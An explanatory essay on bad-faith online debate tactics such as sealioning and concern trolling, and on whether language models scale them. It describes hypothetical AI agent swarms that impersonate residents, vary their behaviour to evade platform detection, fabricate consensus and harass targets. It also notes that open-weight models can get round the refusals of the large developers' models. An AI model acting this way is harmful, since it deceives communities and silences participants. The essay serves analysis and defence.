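# Language models and bad-faith debate in online deliberation

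## Bad-faith debate and the tactics it uses

Bad-faith debate means taking part in a discussion with a hidden aim, such as wearing the other side out, while pretending to seek truth or agreement. The practice is old, but online forums suit it unusually well because strangers can join any conversation, few people give their real names, and many people read without commenting. Internet users have named the most common tactics, including sealioning and concern trolling, and philosophers and linguists have tried to explain why they work. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write this kind of argument in any quantity, which has made bad-faith debate an issue for AI governance.

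In an invented example, a resident writes on her town's online forum that the new cycle lane has made the station junction safer. A man she does not know politely asks whether she has a source. She links to the council's accident figures. He thanks her and asks whether there is any evidence that the lane has made the junction safer. She quotes the figures, which show eleven injuries in the year before the lane opened and four in the year after. He replies that this is interesting but he is still waiting for evidence, and asks what she means by "safer". She explains. He says he is only trying to understand, and asks for a source. On the seventh round she tells him to read what she has already posted and leave her alone. He answers that he has been courteous throughout and is sorry she cannot defend her view.

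Each of his messages is fair when read alone, but nothing she writes changes what he asks next. She has lost an evening, and neighbours who might have added something useful have left the thread. Someone who opens it the next morning finds a calm man and an angry woman, and may well conclude that she had no evidence.

### What deliberation asks of people

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons to form a judgement or reach a decision. Political theorists have argued for decades about what it requires. *Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018) summarises the debate as a list of standards, and the man on the forum does not meet three of them.

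He gives no reasons and doesn't respond to other people's. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* puts a "reason-giving requirement" first among the features of deliberative democracy. It requires people to give each other reasons and to respond to the reasons they get back. Theorists have since widened "reasons" to "relevant considerations", so the resident's account of nearly being knocked off her bicycle would count too.

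The forum man is also insincere in asking his question, though his manners are impeccable. Bächtiger and colleagues ask for sincerity only "in matters of importance" and allow white lies in greetings and compliments, since these help people get along. His question is important enough to require sincerity. He also isn't open to changing his mind, and Bächtiger and colleagues call such openness a central deliberative ideal. A rough test of good faith is therefore whether a person could name any evidence or argument that would change their mind.

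These standards are ideals, and most real discussion falls short of them. Bächtiger and colleagues say this of parliaments, where members often speak to score points. Falling short is different from arguing in bad faith. A partisan who argues stubbornly after announcing that she has come to win the argument isn't deceiving anyone.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished communicative action from strategic action. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding and then act on reasons that each of them was free to accept or reject. In strategic action, a speaker treats other people as things to influence and chooses whatever words will produce the desired result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains, he held that every utterance carries three claims, to truth, to rightness under shared norms and to sincerity, and that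 a listener can reject it on any of the three. Bad-faith debate is strategic action in which the speaker uses language in the ordinary way and lets others wrongly believe that he wants to reach an understanding.

Habermas went further and argued that all strategic speech is parasitic on communicative speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think he failed to prove this, and critics also object that he portrayed strategic actors as selfish loners who cannot cooperate. Neither objection undermines the narrower point that the forum man gets his seven answers only because most people who ask for a source do want one.

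### Five tactics

Sealioning means politely and relentlessly demanding evidence or answers in order to exhaust or provoke the target. The word comes from a strip in David Malki's webcomic Wondermark, published on 19 September 2014. A woman tells a friend that she could do without sea lions. A sea lion appears, apologizes for overhearing, and asks her to back up the statement. It follows her into her house and keeps asking while she tries to eat breakfast and to sleep, protesting, "I have been unfailingly polite, and you have been nothing but rude."

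The strip appeared during Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. The philosopher Martha Claeys (2024) recounts in *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment* that the campaign's supporters sent death and rape threats but also swarmed their targets with innocent-sounding questions. Readers recognised the behaviour at once, and by late October Malki was reporting on Wondermark that they were using "sea lion" as a verb. Some sided with the sea lion, arguing that the woman was the bigot because she had insulted a whole species and refused to explain herself. Malki replied in Wondermark's *2014 Errata* that the sea lion stands for people who behave in a certain way, and that people choose their behaviour but not their race or species. The objectors were partly right, since the sea lion's first question is reasonable, but it is unreasonable for him to follow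 the woman to bed.

The sealion poses as an honest, curious beginner. He picks a public statement and asks for proof, often of something basic or beside the point. He misreads the answer or calls for further clarification, then asks again. When the target snaps or leaves, the sealion points to his own good manners. In a 2017 essay for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, Amy Johnson likened this to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that it can no longer serve its real visitors. The comparison fits because each request looks like ordinary traffic. According to Johnson, the tactic harms both the target, who runs out of patience and time, and the onlookers, who come away thinking the target is unreasonable.

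Concern trolling means posing as a worried ally of a cause in order to weaken it. Nobody seems to know who coined the term, but American political bloggers were using it by 2006, when one of them caught a congressional aide doing it. The aide, Tad Furtado, was policy director to Charles Bass, a Republican congressman from New Hampshire. Furtado posted on liberal blogs as IndyNH and IndieNH, pretending to support Bass's Democratic challenger, Paul Hodes. The New York Sun's *Rep. Bass’s Aide Resigns After Deceptive Blog Posts* reports that he scoffed at a poll that had the two candidates level and suggested that Democrats send their money to closer races elsewhere. The bloggers traced the posts to the House of Representatives' computers, and Furtado resigned. A blogger on Daily Kos (2006) was by then calling his messages "concern troll comments".

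Silicon Valley Watcher's *Bloggers, press expose lying Hill staffer* quotes a post that shows the staffer's method. He apologises for seeming to promote Bass and says he wants "my party" to hit Bass where it hurts, but then advises against attacking him on stem cell research because Bass had been a key supporter of the bill. Laura Clawson, one of the bloggers, told a local newspaper that she saw this act all the time, and that it usually opened with some version of "I hate to say something against a Democrat, but".

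Furtado was trying to deceive the readers. Mike Caulfield, who ran another of the blogs, said the comments made it look as if even an ardent Democrat had doubts about the story. People give extra weight to criticism from someone whose loyalties run the other way, and a concern troll exploits this by faking those loyalties. A fact-checker would have been little help, because Bass may well have supported the bill, and Furtado's lie was about his own identity. Concern trolls imitate loyal dissent, which every movement needs, and a group that learns to suspect them may start to treat its own internal critics as infiltrators.

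"Just asking questions" is the practice of phrasing an accusation or a false claim as a question to avoid having to defend it. The speaker lets the audience supply the answer and, when challenged, denies having claimed anything. The name comes from the stock reply to criticism ("I'm not saying it was a conspiracy, I'm just asking questions"), but the practice is older. Bertrand Russell's essay *16 Questions on the Assassination* used it to insinuate that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald had killed President Kennedy, and the television series *Ancient Aliens* later used it as a format.

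In *Just asking questions*, the linguist Tom Roberts models why a speaker would ask a question instead of making a statement. Suppose the speaker wants a listener to believe a conspiracy theory that the listener considers almost certainly false. Asserting the theory puts the speaker on record, which risks their reputation and sometimes a lawsuit, and a listener with no special reason to trust the speaker will probably reject it anyway. Asking whether the theory is true commits the speaker to nothing. People do not normally ask what they already know, so the question also implies that the matter is unsettled, and a listener who had ruled the theory out may now consider it slightly more likely. Roberts adds that listeners who reach an answer by themselves feel they have discovered it, and suggests that such beliefs last.

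In Roberts's model, a speaker's authority is the probability the listener assigns to the speaker knowing the answer. When authority is high, asking a question loses much of its advantage, because the listener would believe a flat assertion. The tactic should therefore appeal most to speakers of middling credibility, which describes most strangers on a forum. This prediction is theoretical and has no experiment behind it. Roberts also concedes that someone who only ever asks questions will come to look indecisive.

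Bad-faith questioning imitates open-minded inquiry, and its main victims are onlookers. The philosopher Kelly Weirich (2023) lists three things that can make a question objectionable: a false presupposition, a bad-faith motive, or harmful consequences. Only the motive makes the question bad-faith. A journalist, for example, can sincerely ask a question that is loaded and damaging.

The Gish gallop is the tactic of making more weak claims than an opponent has time to answer. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who led the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, named it after the creationist debater Duane Gish. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) advises scientists against sharing a stage with creationists and gives an example. A creationist can say in one sentence that the famous palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said the fossil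 record does not support gradual evolution. The scientist must then explain that Gould was talking about the rate of evolution and never doubted that it happened, and that a scientist's fame does not make a claim true. The creationist has 45 minutes or an hour to make more such claims, and if the scientist refutes two of them, the audience still goes home thinking "Yeah, but" about a third.

As a remedy, Scott proposed debating one narrow topic at a time, with ten minutes for a claim, five for the rebuttal and two for a reply. She wrote that Gish's organisation, the Institute for Creation Research, always refused this format. Her account deserves some caution because she was a campaigner, and because she also reports that creationist audiences arrived by the busload. Such a crowd would have cheered its own debater whatever tactics he used. The gallop is aimed at the audience, and it resembles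 an honest case built from many independent pieces of evidence. Its claims need not be false. Scott's later definition, which NCSE quoted in 2023, covers information "accurate or not", so long as the opponent cannot deal with it in the time available. Online threads have no time limit, but readers' limited patience has much the same effect.

Deflection means responding to a claim without engaging it. Textbooks of fallacies have long listed personal attack and change of subject, while "whataboutism", the habit of meeting one accusation with another, goes back to the "whataboutery" of Northern Irish politics in the 1970s. On the town forum, deflection would take the form of a reply asking what the council has done about the potholes on Mill Road, or whether the resident happens to own a bicycle shop. The deflector appears to reply but raises a related topic that stirs stronger feelings. The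 others take up that topic, and the original point is lost. Deflection is hard to ban because its honest counterparts are so useful. Asking whether someone applies a principle consistently, or has money at stake, is often the right thing to do, and becomes deflection when it takes the place of an answer.

### Harassment that looks friendly

Claeys has given the fullest philosophical account of any of these tactics. She argues that sealioning is harassment and that its friendliness makes it effective. She starts from the legal scholar Anita Bernstein's definition of harassment as unwelcome conduct that has "the purpose or effect" of creating a hostile environment.

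On this account, sealioning has two goals. The political goal is to prevent action: while the target answers questions she is not doing her own work, and the questioner's evident willingness to talk excuses him from acting. Claeys compares it to a filibuster. The epistemic goal is to undermine the target's authority, since anyone pressed for long enough will contradict herself, lose her temper or go quiet, all of which look like defeat. The target is in a double bind, because answering drains her and declining makes her seem to have no answer.

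Claeys's most contentious claim, which follows from the words "or effect", is that a well-meaning person can sealion too. In the summer of 2020, the host of a Flemish talk show repeatedly asked the Belgian-Iranian actress and playwright Sachli Gholamalizad whether the racism she had experienced was real, whether she had simply met a few bad apples, and whether she had cultivated the image of an outsider. She had expected to discuss her work, and she grew visibly tired. The host bore her no ill will; he thanked her and told her she had changed his views. Claeys still counts the interview as sealioning because she considers the host's ignorance culpable. She argues that anyone preparing a national broadcast on racism should know the basics, and that ignorance is less excusable the more evidence is available. She also calls the host's attitude bad faith, but in Jean-Paul Sartre's sense of self-deception.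 Sartre described a waiter so absorbed in acting like a waiter that he is no longer being himself, and Claeys thinks the host was playing at being a good host in the same way.

She adds that sealions are most effective against people who are already given less credibility, such as women in gaming or immigrants describing racism. When one of them finally loses patience, the outburst reinforces the prejudice against them. This is partly why she wants onlookers to step in, since a bystander can say "she has already answered that" without being caught in the double bind.

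If intent is unnecessary, though, something else has to separate the sealion from a persistent learner. Claeys's answer is listening. If the host had asked about racism once, taken in the reply and moved on, she would not call it harassment. A sealion is given clear information and asks the same question again, slightly reworded. The great advantage of this test is that it doesn't require guessing at motives, but people can disagree about whether the information was clear. The evidence of racism in Belgium was plentiful, but on a disputed matter the target may believe she has settled the question while a sincere sceptic believes she has not. She can then end the argument by accusing the sceptic of sealioning. In a survey that the journal *First Monday* published in 2016, users of a Gamergate forum on Reddit complained that opponents used the word to silence legitimate requests for proof.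 These users were not neutral witnesses, but the risk they described is real.

A sharper version of the test is whether the next question depends on the last answer. A learner who remains unconvinced can say what is missing. On the town forum, a learner might have pointed out that eleven and four are small numbers and asked whether injuries also fell at junctions without a cycle lane. That question is harder than any the man asked and would take the resident longer to answer, but it moves the discussion forward. The man could have written all seven of his questions before she replied to the first. A newcomer who asks once what a hundred others have asked before also passes the test, however tired the person answering may be. But a skilled sealion can pass too, by quoting each answer back before ignoring it. It seems better to keep "sealioning" for the deliberate tactic and to say that the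 talk-show host did some of the same damage without meaning to.

### Three separate harms

Bad-faith tactics do three kinds of damage, and a tactic can do one without the others. The first is that people change their beliefs about the subject because of arguments that the speaker may not believe. The Gish gallop and "just asking questions" are mostly used for this. The second is that participants become exhausted. They use up their time and goodwill on a dispute that cannot end, and then post less or leave. A sealion can cause this without persuading any reader that the junction is dangerous. The third is that people get a false impression of what others think. Furtado needed Democrats to believe that fellow Democrats had given up on the race, so that they would send their money to Connecticut, and he could do this without converting any of them to Bass's politics.

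Each harm needs its own evidence. An experiment in which readers change their answers to a survey question measures the first harm but is little help in estimating how many regulars have quit a forum. A count of fake accounts is evidence of the third harm only if real people saw the posts and took them for public opinion. Intuition is a poor guide to how much of each harm the tactics cause in practice, so researchers need to measure it.

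A language model is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Before writing each reply, it processes the conversation so far and any instructions about whom to impersonate. An invented persona, with details such as a home town, a job and a dislike of cycle lanes, can therefore shape the fiftieth message as easily as the first. As long as those details are in its input, the model can keep up the persona without the memory and patience a human impostor needs.

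## Three views of what language models change

The man on the town forum had to write his seven questions himself. A language model could write them for him, and people who study online manipulation disagree about how much that changes. One camp argues that the need for human labour limited bad-faith debate and that models remove this limit. Its critics reply that text was already easy to produce, and that manipulators are held back by a lack of attention and a willing audience. A third view is that others may take honest people for liars or machines.

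These positions partly concern different harms. A person can consistently believe that models make it much easier to exhaust people and doubt that they will swing many elections.

### Labour as the limit

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) set out the labour argument in detail in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. *Science* published the paper in January 2026, and its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists, the journalist Maria Ressa and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions as they go, need little human supervision, and can work on several platforms. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by reading a thread, planning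 a reply and posting it.

Schroeder and colleagues draw a comparison with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake accounts on Twitter around the American election of 2016. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not dismiss the operation, since it also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. They treat its results as a sign of what such a campaign can achieve when people write the messages. Staff cost money, work at a human pace and can test only a few versions of a message.

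An account that appears on the day of a dispute looks more suspicious than one that has seemed like a neighbour for a year. An agent posing as a resident on the town forum could spend months asking about bin collections and missing cats before it mentioned the cycle lane. The congressional aide Tad Furtado used only two names, which were barely different, before bloggers caught him. Schroeder and colleagues think that agents could stay in a community long enough to gradually shift its discussion, and even its language and symbols.

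One operator could run thousands of these personas. Each would adapt to its own conversation, and a central program would periodically realign their storylines. Platforms have generally found fake networks by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, and agents that vary their slang, photographs and posting hours show fewer of these similarities. The agents could also test many wordings, measure which ones people respond to, and spread those across the network faster than a human team could.

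An operator with these abilities could fabricate a consensus. The operator would plant one opinion in several communities that rarely talk to each other and have the personas like each other's posts, so that the opinion seems to have support on all sides. Real users would see what looks like a majority, move their views towards it and pass it on to friends. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a crowd's combined judgement is good only when its members judge independently. Thirty neighbours who separately reach an opinion are much better evidence than one neighbour with thirty accounts, but a reader who cannot tell them apart will give both the same weight.

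Suppose 40 residents are discussing the cycle lane and ten of them, or 25 per cent, oppose it. A man with three spare accounts can raise the apparent opposition to 13 out of 43, or 30 per cent. An operator with 30 personas can raise it to 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent, so a majority now seems to oppose the lane. No resident has changed their mind yet. Whether any do depends on how strongly people follow an apparent majority of strangers. Schroeder and colleagues assume this influence more than they demonstrate it.

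The same agents could wear people down because they are available at all hours. Schroeder and colleagues call this endurance "a weapon against limited human efforts". The researchers describe thousands of personas harassing a journalist or an academic with messages that look spontaneous and change with each reply. The target may withdraw from public life before a platform's staff work out that the critics are machines.

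Some experts consider this use of text more dangerous than faked video, which is better known. Respondents to a survey in *The Verification Crisis* (2026) warned of industrial-scale astroturfing (making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion). One AI researcher among them thought personalised one-to-one persuasion by text was a bigger threat to democracy than a fake video, because fact-checkers can debunk a video. Fact-checkers have no single item to examine when people have a false impression of what their neighbours think.

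Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check who is posting. In a later paper on Africa, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), a mostly different group, are even more cautious about the present. They report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They divide AI-enabled campaigns into four levels. At the first, people use models to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, people direct a set of synthetic personas. At the third, agents adapt the campaign themselves with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The researchers expect hybrid operations to come before autonomous ones, with people supplying judgement, local knowledge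 and established accounts while models supply the volume.

Bad-faith debate requires only the lower half of this ladder. The forum man could paste the resident's answer into a chatbot and ask for another polite question. Even if he ran 30 personas by hand, he would still be on the second level. The absence of autonomous swarms is therefore little reassurance for a small forum.

### What a question costs

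Effort asymmetry is the gap between the effort of making a challenge and the effort of answering it. Suppose a challenge takes *a* minutes to make and *d* minutes to answer fully. An attacker working steadily makes 60/*a* challenges an hour, which take *d*/*a* hours to answer, so one attacker occupies *d*/*a* defenders. Automation increases this ratio by reducing *a*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the forum man takes two minutes to ask a question, and a proper answer, with the accident figures looked up and linked, takes twelve. Then *d*/*a* is 6, and he can keep six residents busy. This is a nuisance, but it has a natural limit because it uses up his evening too.

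With a language model, *a* falls close to zero but doesn't reach it, because someone has to set the model up. If an operator spends an hour writing instructions and the model then posts 1,000 questions, each question takes 0.06 minutes (3.6 seconds) of the operator's time. The same operator now occupies 200 defenders. If the hour yields 10,000 questions, the operator occupies 2,000 defenders, and the number keeps rising as *a* shrinks.

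The ratio is a ceiling because it assumes that someone answers every question, and no town forum has 2,000 people prepared to discuss a cycle lane. Residents lose twelve minutes for each question they choose to answer, and their total loss cannot exceed the time they are willing to give. If together they are willing to give 50 hours a week, an attacker who could use up 200 hours does no more damage than one who could use up 50. Questions that take little effort to produce therefore matter most to communities that a human attacker could not have exhausted alone, and change little in places where a few obsessive people had already driven everyone else away.

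The calculation also leaves out some of the attacker's costs. Schroeder and colleagues, in the paper on Africa, cite experiments in which small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight, wrote short political messages in character on ordinary hardware. They add that this does not establish the cost of a complete campaign. An operator also needs accounts that pass the forum's sign-up checks, and someone to step in when a persona makes a factual mistake, such as praising a pub that closed in 2019.

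### Attention as the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". Their main argument is that extra misinformation spreads only if people want more than they can find or producers struggle to make enough, and they see no evidence of either. False stories are already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumes very few of them. A small group of very active users, who have little trust in institutions or strong partisan loyalties, seeks out such stories and consumes most of them. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

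Simon, Altay and Mercier also think better writing would not help liars much. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved falsehoods, and those outlets can use the same tools. They cite an estimate that, because misleading content is so much rarer than reliable content, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times more than it increased the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. AI also lowers the cost of writing a falsehood tailored to one person, but not the cost of getting it in front of that person.

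Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject after the elections of 2023 and 2024. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they conclude that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen. They say the fear of sheer quantity rests on three premises: that AI helps liars more than honest writers, that people see what the liars produce, and that it persuades them. They accept the first for the sake of argument. They call the second the main bottleneck, because attention is limited and political messages compete with entertainment and with each other. They challenge the third with a long record of campaigns that failed to persuade. In one large study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

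Simon and Altay also consider whether machine text could spoil public debate without changing any votes. They are unconvinced, because people who rely on a few trusted sources have little reason to be confused by strangers, but they concede that AI text could have more influence where few other messages circulate. As of 2025, they knew of no good evidence that a model is more persuasive because it never gets tired. They argue that people seldom change their politics to match those of a long-term partner, so a chatbot companion seems unlikely to change their politics either.

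The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, whose subtitle states that technology "isn't the problem—or the solution". They argue that distributing falsehoods is harder than producing them. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes this focus on cost and distribution and emphasizes social context, which affects whether content resonates with people at all. On that account, a persona with perfect grammar can still fail on a town forum if its posts show no knowledge of a local dispute, such as one over a bypass.

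This is strong evidence about mass persuasion, but it is less informative about bad-faith debate, because delivery works so differently. The publisher of a false news story has to find readers, whereas a reply to the resident's post goes straight to someone who is already waiting for responses. A sealion can reach her even if nobody on the forum wants one there. Simon and Altay's evidence is also mostly about beliefs and votes, while the resident lost an evening without changing her beliefs about the junction.

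False consensus falls in between. Thirty personas would be a negligible share of the voices in a national election, but they can form a majority in a neighbourhood thread with 40 participants, and Simon and Altay's concession applies to quiet places like this. Geography also matters. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, while the later swarm paper is about Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict and press restrictions leave people with fewer sources to trust.

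An operation may be trying to deflect a country's attention rather than persuade anyone. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University tracked a Russian campaign's invented stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce this research in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* by observing that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about.

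People who follow real influence campaigns tend to hold a view between the other two. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network analysis company Graphika, found that AI had made such campaigns faster and larger. Renée DiResta, who used to lead research at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

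Both sides can cite the Internet Research Agency's campaign as evidence. Those who think attention is the limit can note that most users never saw its posts and that those who did seem to have ignored them. Schroeder and colleagues can answer that its staff were too few and too slow. The 2016 Twitter data cannot settle this, because there was no machine-run campaign that year to compare with the human one.

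### Answering with machines, or not answering

The calculation of costs assumed that residents write every answer themselves and that they answer every question. They need not do either.

A resident can ask a chatbot to draft the reply, then check it and post it. DiResta (2026) describes a more ambitious version in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. She has been building a program that drafts notes for Community Notes, the system on X in which users propose corrections to posts and other users rate them. People still judge the drafts, and a note appears only when enough raters with diverse perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate.

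Schroeder and colleagues doubt that such help will even things out. They argue that platforms often reward outrage and fear over careful writing, and that honest groups cannot use the deception and impersonation that make malicious swarms effective. They also warn that defenders who flood a platform with their own agents would drown out the people they meant to protect. People may dismiss a machine's arguments, too. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Beliefs shifted overall, but the participants most invested in a theory often resisted. One told the chatbot, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." This resistance matters less on the town forum,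 where the resident writes for onlookers and has no hope of convincing the man.

She can also decline to answer. If a sealion asks for the accident figures a second time, she need only link to the first reply, if she responds at all, and she need not rebut every claim in a gallop of forty weak ones. The table extends the earlier illustration to both responses, assuming that she spends two minutes reading a question and checking a machine's draft, or half a minute reading a question and ignoring it.

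| What defenders do with each question | Minutes per question | Defenders occupied by a person typing (2 minutes per question) | Defenders occupied by an operator with a model (0.06 minutes per question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a full answer | 12 | 6 | 200 |
| Check and post a model's draft | 2 | 1 | 33 |
| Read it and ignore it | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 |

Either reply is enough against a person. But the residents lose more time reading and ignoring the automated operator's questions than they lost answering the man's in full. To keep up, they would have to spend less than 3.6 seconds on each question, which is barely enough time to read it. They would have to let software sort the questions or limit how many anyone may ask, and both measures will sometimes exclude someone who sincerely wants an answer.

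Silence has other drawbacks not included in the table. Claeys's double bind still applies, since onlookers may take silence for defeat. Some recipients also cannot stay silent. A planning office that has invited comments has to deal with what arrives, which is why agentic flooding, a surge of requests from AI agents, worries public bodies more than it worries bloggers.

### Suspicion as the greater harm

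In October 2026 a story spread on social media that Ukrainian strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, had silenced Russia's bots. Viral posts applied it to supporters of the AfD in Germany, of Reform UK and of the American MAGA movement. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* checked these claims and found no notable decline. *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) reported that the evidence did not support the story and that researchers' shrinking access to platform data made it harder to check. Experts quoted in *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (Combs, 2026) said that people had begun to "see what they wanted to see" in the data.

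In *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), the Ukrainian outlet Texty (2026) quotes DiResta's explanation of the story's appeal. The story offered a victory over a common enemy and supported the comforting belief that one's political opponents are not real. Someone who holds that belief has no reason to listen to those opponents.

The argument that suspicion does more harm than the tactics themselves is easier to piece together from several writers than to find complete in one. It starts from evidence that people are poor judges of who is fake. In a 2023 Indiana University study summarised by Texty, participants overestimated how common bots were and how well they could spot them, and thought other people were more easily influenced than themselves. People also use "bot" loosely for spammers, false profiles and fully automated accounts, so a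 user can dismiss an opponent as a bot without considering anything the opponent has written. Simon and Altay report a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were on average good at recognising false news and typically erred by doubting true news.

An accusation of bad faith is also unusually hard to answer, because readers can't check a person's sincerity as they can a statistic, and a long, patient attempt to prove it in a forum post looks much like sealioning. The accusation is therefore useful to people who would rather not reply. If a resident asks three times why the cycle lane stops short of the school, a councillor with no good answer can call her a troll and move on. Gamergate supporters had their own motives for complaining that opponents misused the word "sealion", but misuse by a public official can have a far greater effect.

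Most people who ask tiresome questions are probably sincere, so even a fairly careful moderator will mostly suspect sincere people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 persistent questioners are sincere. A moderator who wrongly suspects one in five of the sincere ones will turn away 19 of them to stop at most five insincere ones.

Language models add a new group to those at risk of false accusation: people who use chatbots to help express their own views. A resident whose first language is Polish might write about her experience of the junction and ask a chatbot to correct the English. The views and the near miss with the van are her own, but the corrected prose is smooth and slightly impersonal, and a neighbour calls her a bot. Although Schroeder and colleagues fear swarms, they accept that AI tools could widen civic participation by helping people who lack fluency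 or time, provided that users disclose the tools and do not impersonate anyone. Disclosure is difficult in a suspicious forum because it gives a resident's critics a reason to stop reading. Software designed to detect machine-written text also makes errors.

In *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, Sanchez (2026) writes that AI has made public comments easier to produce and much harder to trust. He contrasts comments with ballots, where each registered voter counts once and nobody can produce 20,000 votes overnight. He also cites a study of 115 Californian cities, in which the people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than the average person in their community. If planners respond to AI by discounting written comments, they return influence to the people who have time to speak at hearings.

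Schroeder and colleagues describe a similar drift online. When users and ranking algorithms stop trusting unknown accounts, they may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which makes ordinary participants less visible. Some manipulators may even welcome exposure, because news of fake accounts makes people doubt real ones. A swarm could also exploit this distrust by reporting its opponents as bots.

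The Yandex episode and the Indiana study are good evidence that people see bots that are not there, but they don't show how much harm this suspicion does, because neither measures how many honest participants gave up after someone accused them. A rule that everyone should assume good faith might reduce suspicion, but it would also help sealions, who rely on that assumption. It may be better to judge the conduct rather than the author, since a reader can tell whether a question takes account of the last answer without knowing who or what wrote it.

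### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can measure. Making attacks easier matters only if the attacks work, so it helps to know whether targets leave and whether onlookers form a false impression when people use these tactics. If sealioning by humans seldom drives anyone out of a forum, language models that make it easier would produce a large supply of something fairly harmless.

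Simon and Altay's scepticism about persuasion rests partly on decades of weak results from political advertising, but language models, unlike advertisements, can reply to people. Controlled experiments have tested how far models move opinion, and another experiment tested this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, with users who did not know they were talking to a machine.

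Settling the disagreement over attention requires finding out where people have used machine-written arguments, and how many real readers saw them and replied. A campaign of 10,000 posts that nobody reads would support the sceptics, but a small campaign that took over a planning consultation would not.

The argument about suspicion depends on how reliably readers, moderators and software can tell bad faith and machine authorship from honest comment. If they rarely made mistakes, few sincere people would suffer from their vigilance. The more mistakes they make, the stronger the argument for not policing authorship.

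Forum rules and design could change the figures in the table, for example by limiting how often an account may post or by letting residents ignore a repeated question without appearing to have lost the argument. The attacker's effort also stays near zero only while some capable model will write the eighth polite request for a source. Refusals by the large developers' models achieve less if an open-weight model will write it instead.

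## What these tactics do when people use them

Researchers have studied some bad-faith tactics far more than others. Psychologists have run experiments on insinuating questions since the early 1980s, and leaked emails let political scientists closely study one government's hired commenters. Philosophers have written about sealioning and concern trolling, but apparently no experiment has measured how either affects targets or readers, so researchers can only infer those effects from related evidence.

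### How common bad faith is

The most direct attempt to count bad-faith replies is *In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Maryland. The researchers collected 31,283 unique replies on X to 601 posts by mainstream American news organisations and government agencies. These were all the posts from 2024 with at least 100 comments. Two people labelled 397 randomly chosen replies as good or bad faith, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 68.3 per cent of these replies to be in bad faith.

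That figure depends on a very broad definition of bad faith. The codebook's signs include misrepresenting facts and derailing the conversation, but also sarcasm, insults, provocation, "lack of depth" and simple solutions to complex problems. In one published example, a reply to NASA's announcement of a crewed launch calls the astronauts "So so old" and suggests sending a nurse. The reply is rude, but its writer probably wasn't hiding anything.

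Coders using the same codebook would miss the man on the town forum. The codebook lists inquiry, relevance and a respectful tone as signs of good faith, and the coders judged each reply against only the post it answered. They would probably code all seven of his questions as good faith, but might code the resident's last message, which told him to leave her alone, as bad faith. The 68.3 per cent is better read as a measure of hostile or careless replies to famous accounts than as a count of people with hidden aims.

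The percentages also vary within the paper. ChatGPT, which matched the human labels 89 per cent of the time, labelled 75.1 per cent of the full set as bad faith. The mix of replies may explain the gap between this figure and the one for the hand-labelled sample. Replies to news organisations were more often in bad faith than replies to government agencies (79.2 per cent against 60.3). These rates imply that only about 42 per cent of the hand-labelled replies were to news organisations, which wrote 73 per cent of the posts. For verified accounts, the abstract gives 91.7 per cent, but the results section gives 81.3 per cent for the full set and 78.1 per cent for the hand-labelled sample, which are the better figures to use. The rates for unverified accounts were lower, at 71.5 per cent for the full set and 62.2 per cent for the sample.

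X places verified users' replies higher on the page, at 33rd on average compared with 60th for everyone else. Chen and colleagues worry that this amplifies bad faith, but they found no significant relation between a reply's position and its chance of being in good faith. People who read only the top replies may therefore not see more bad faith than people who scroll down.

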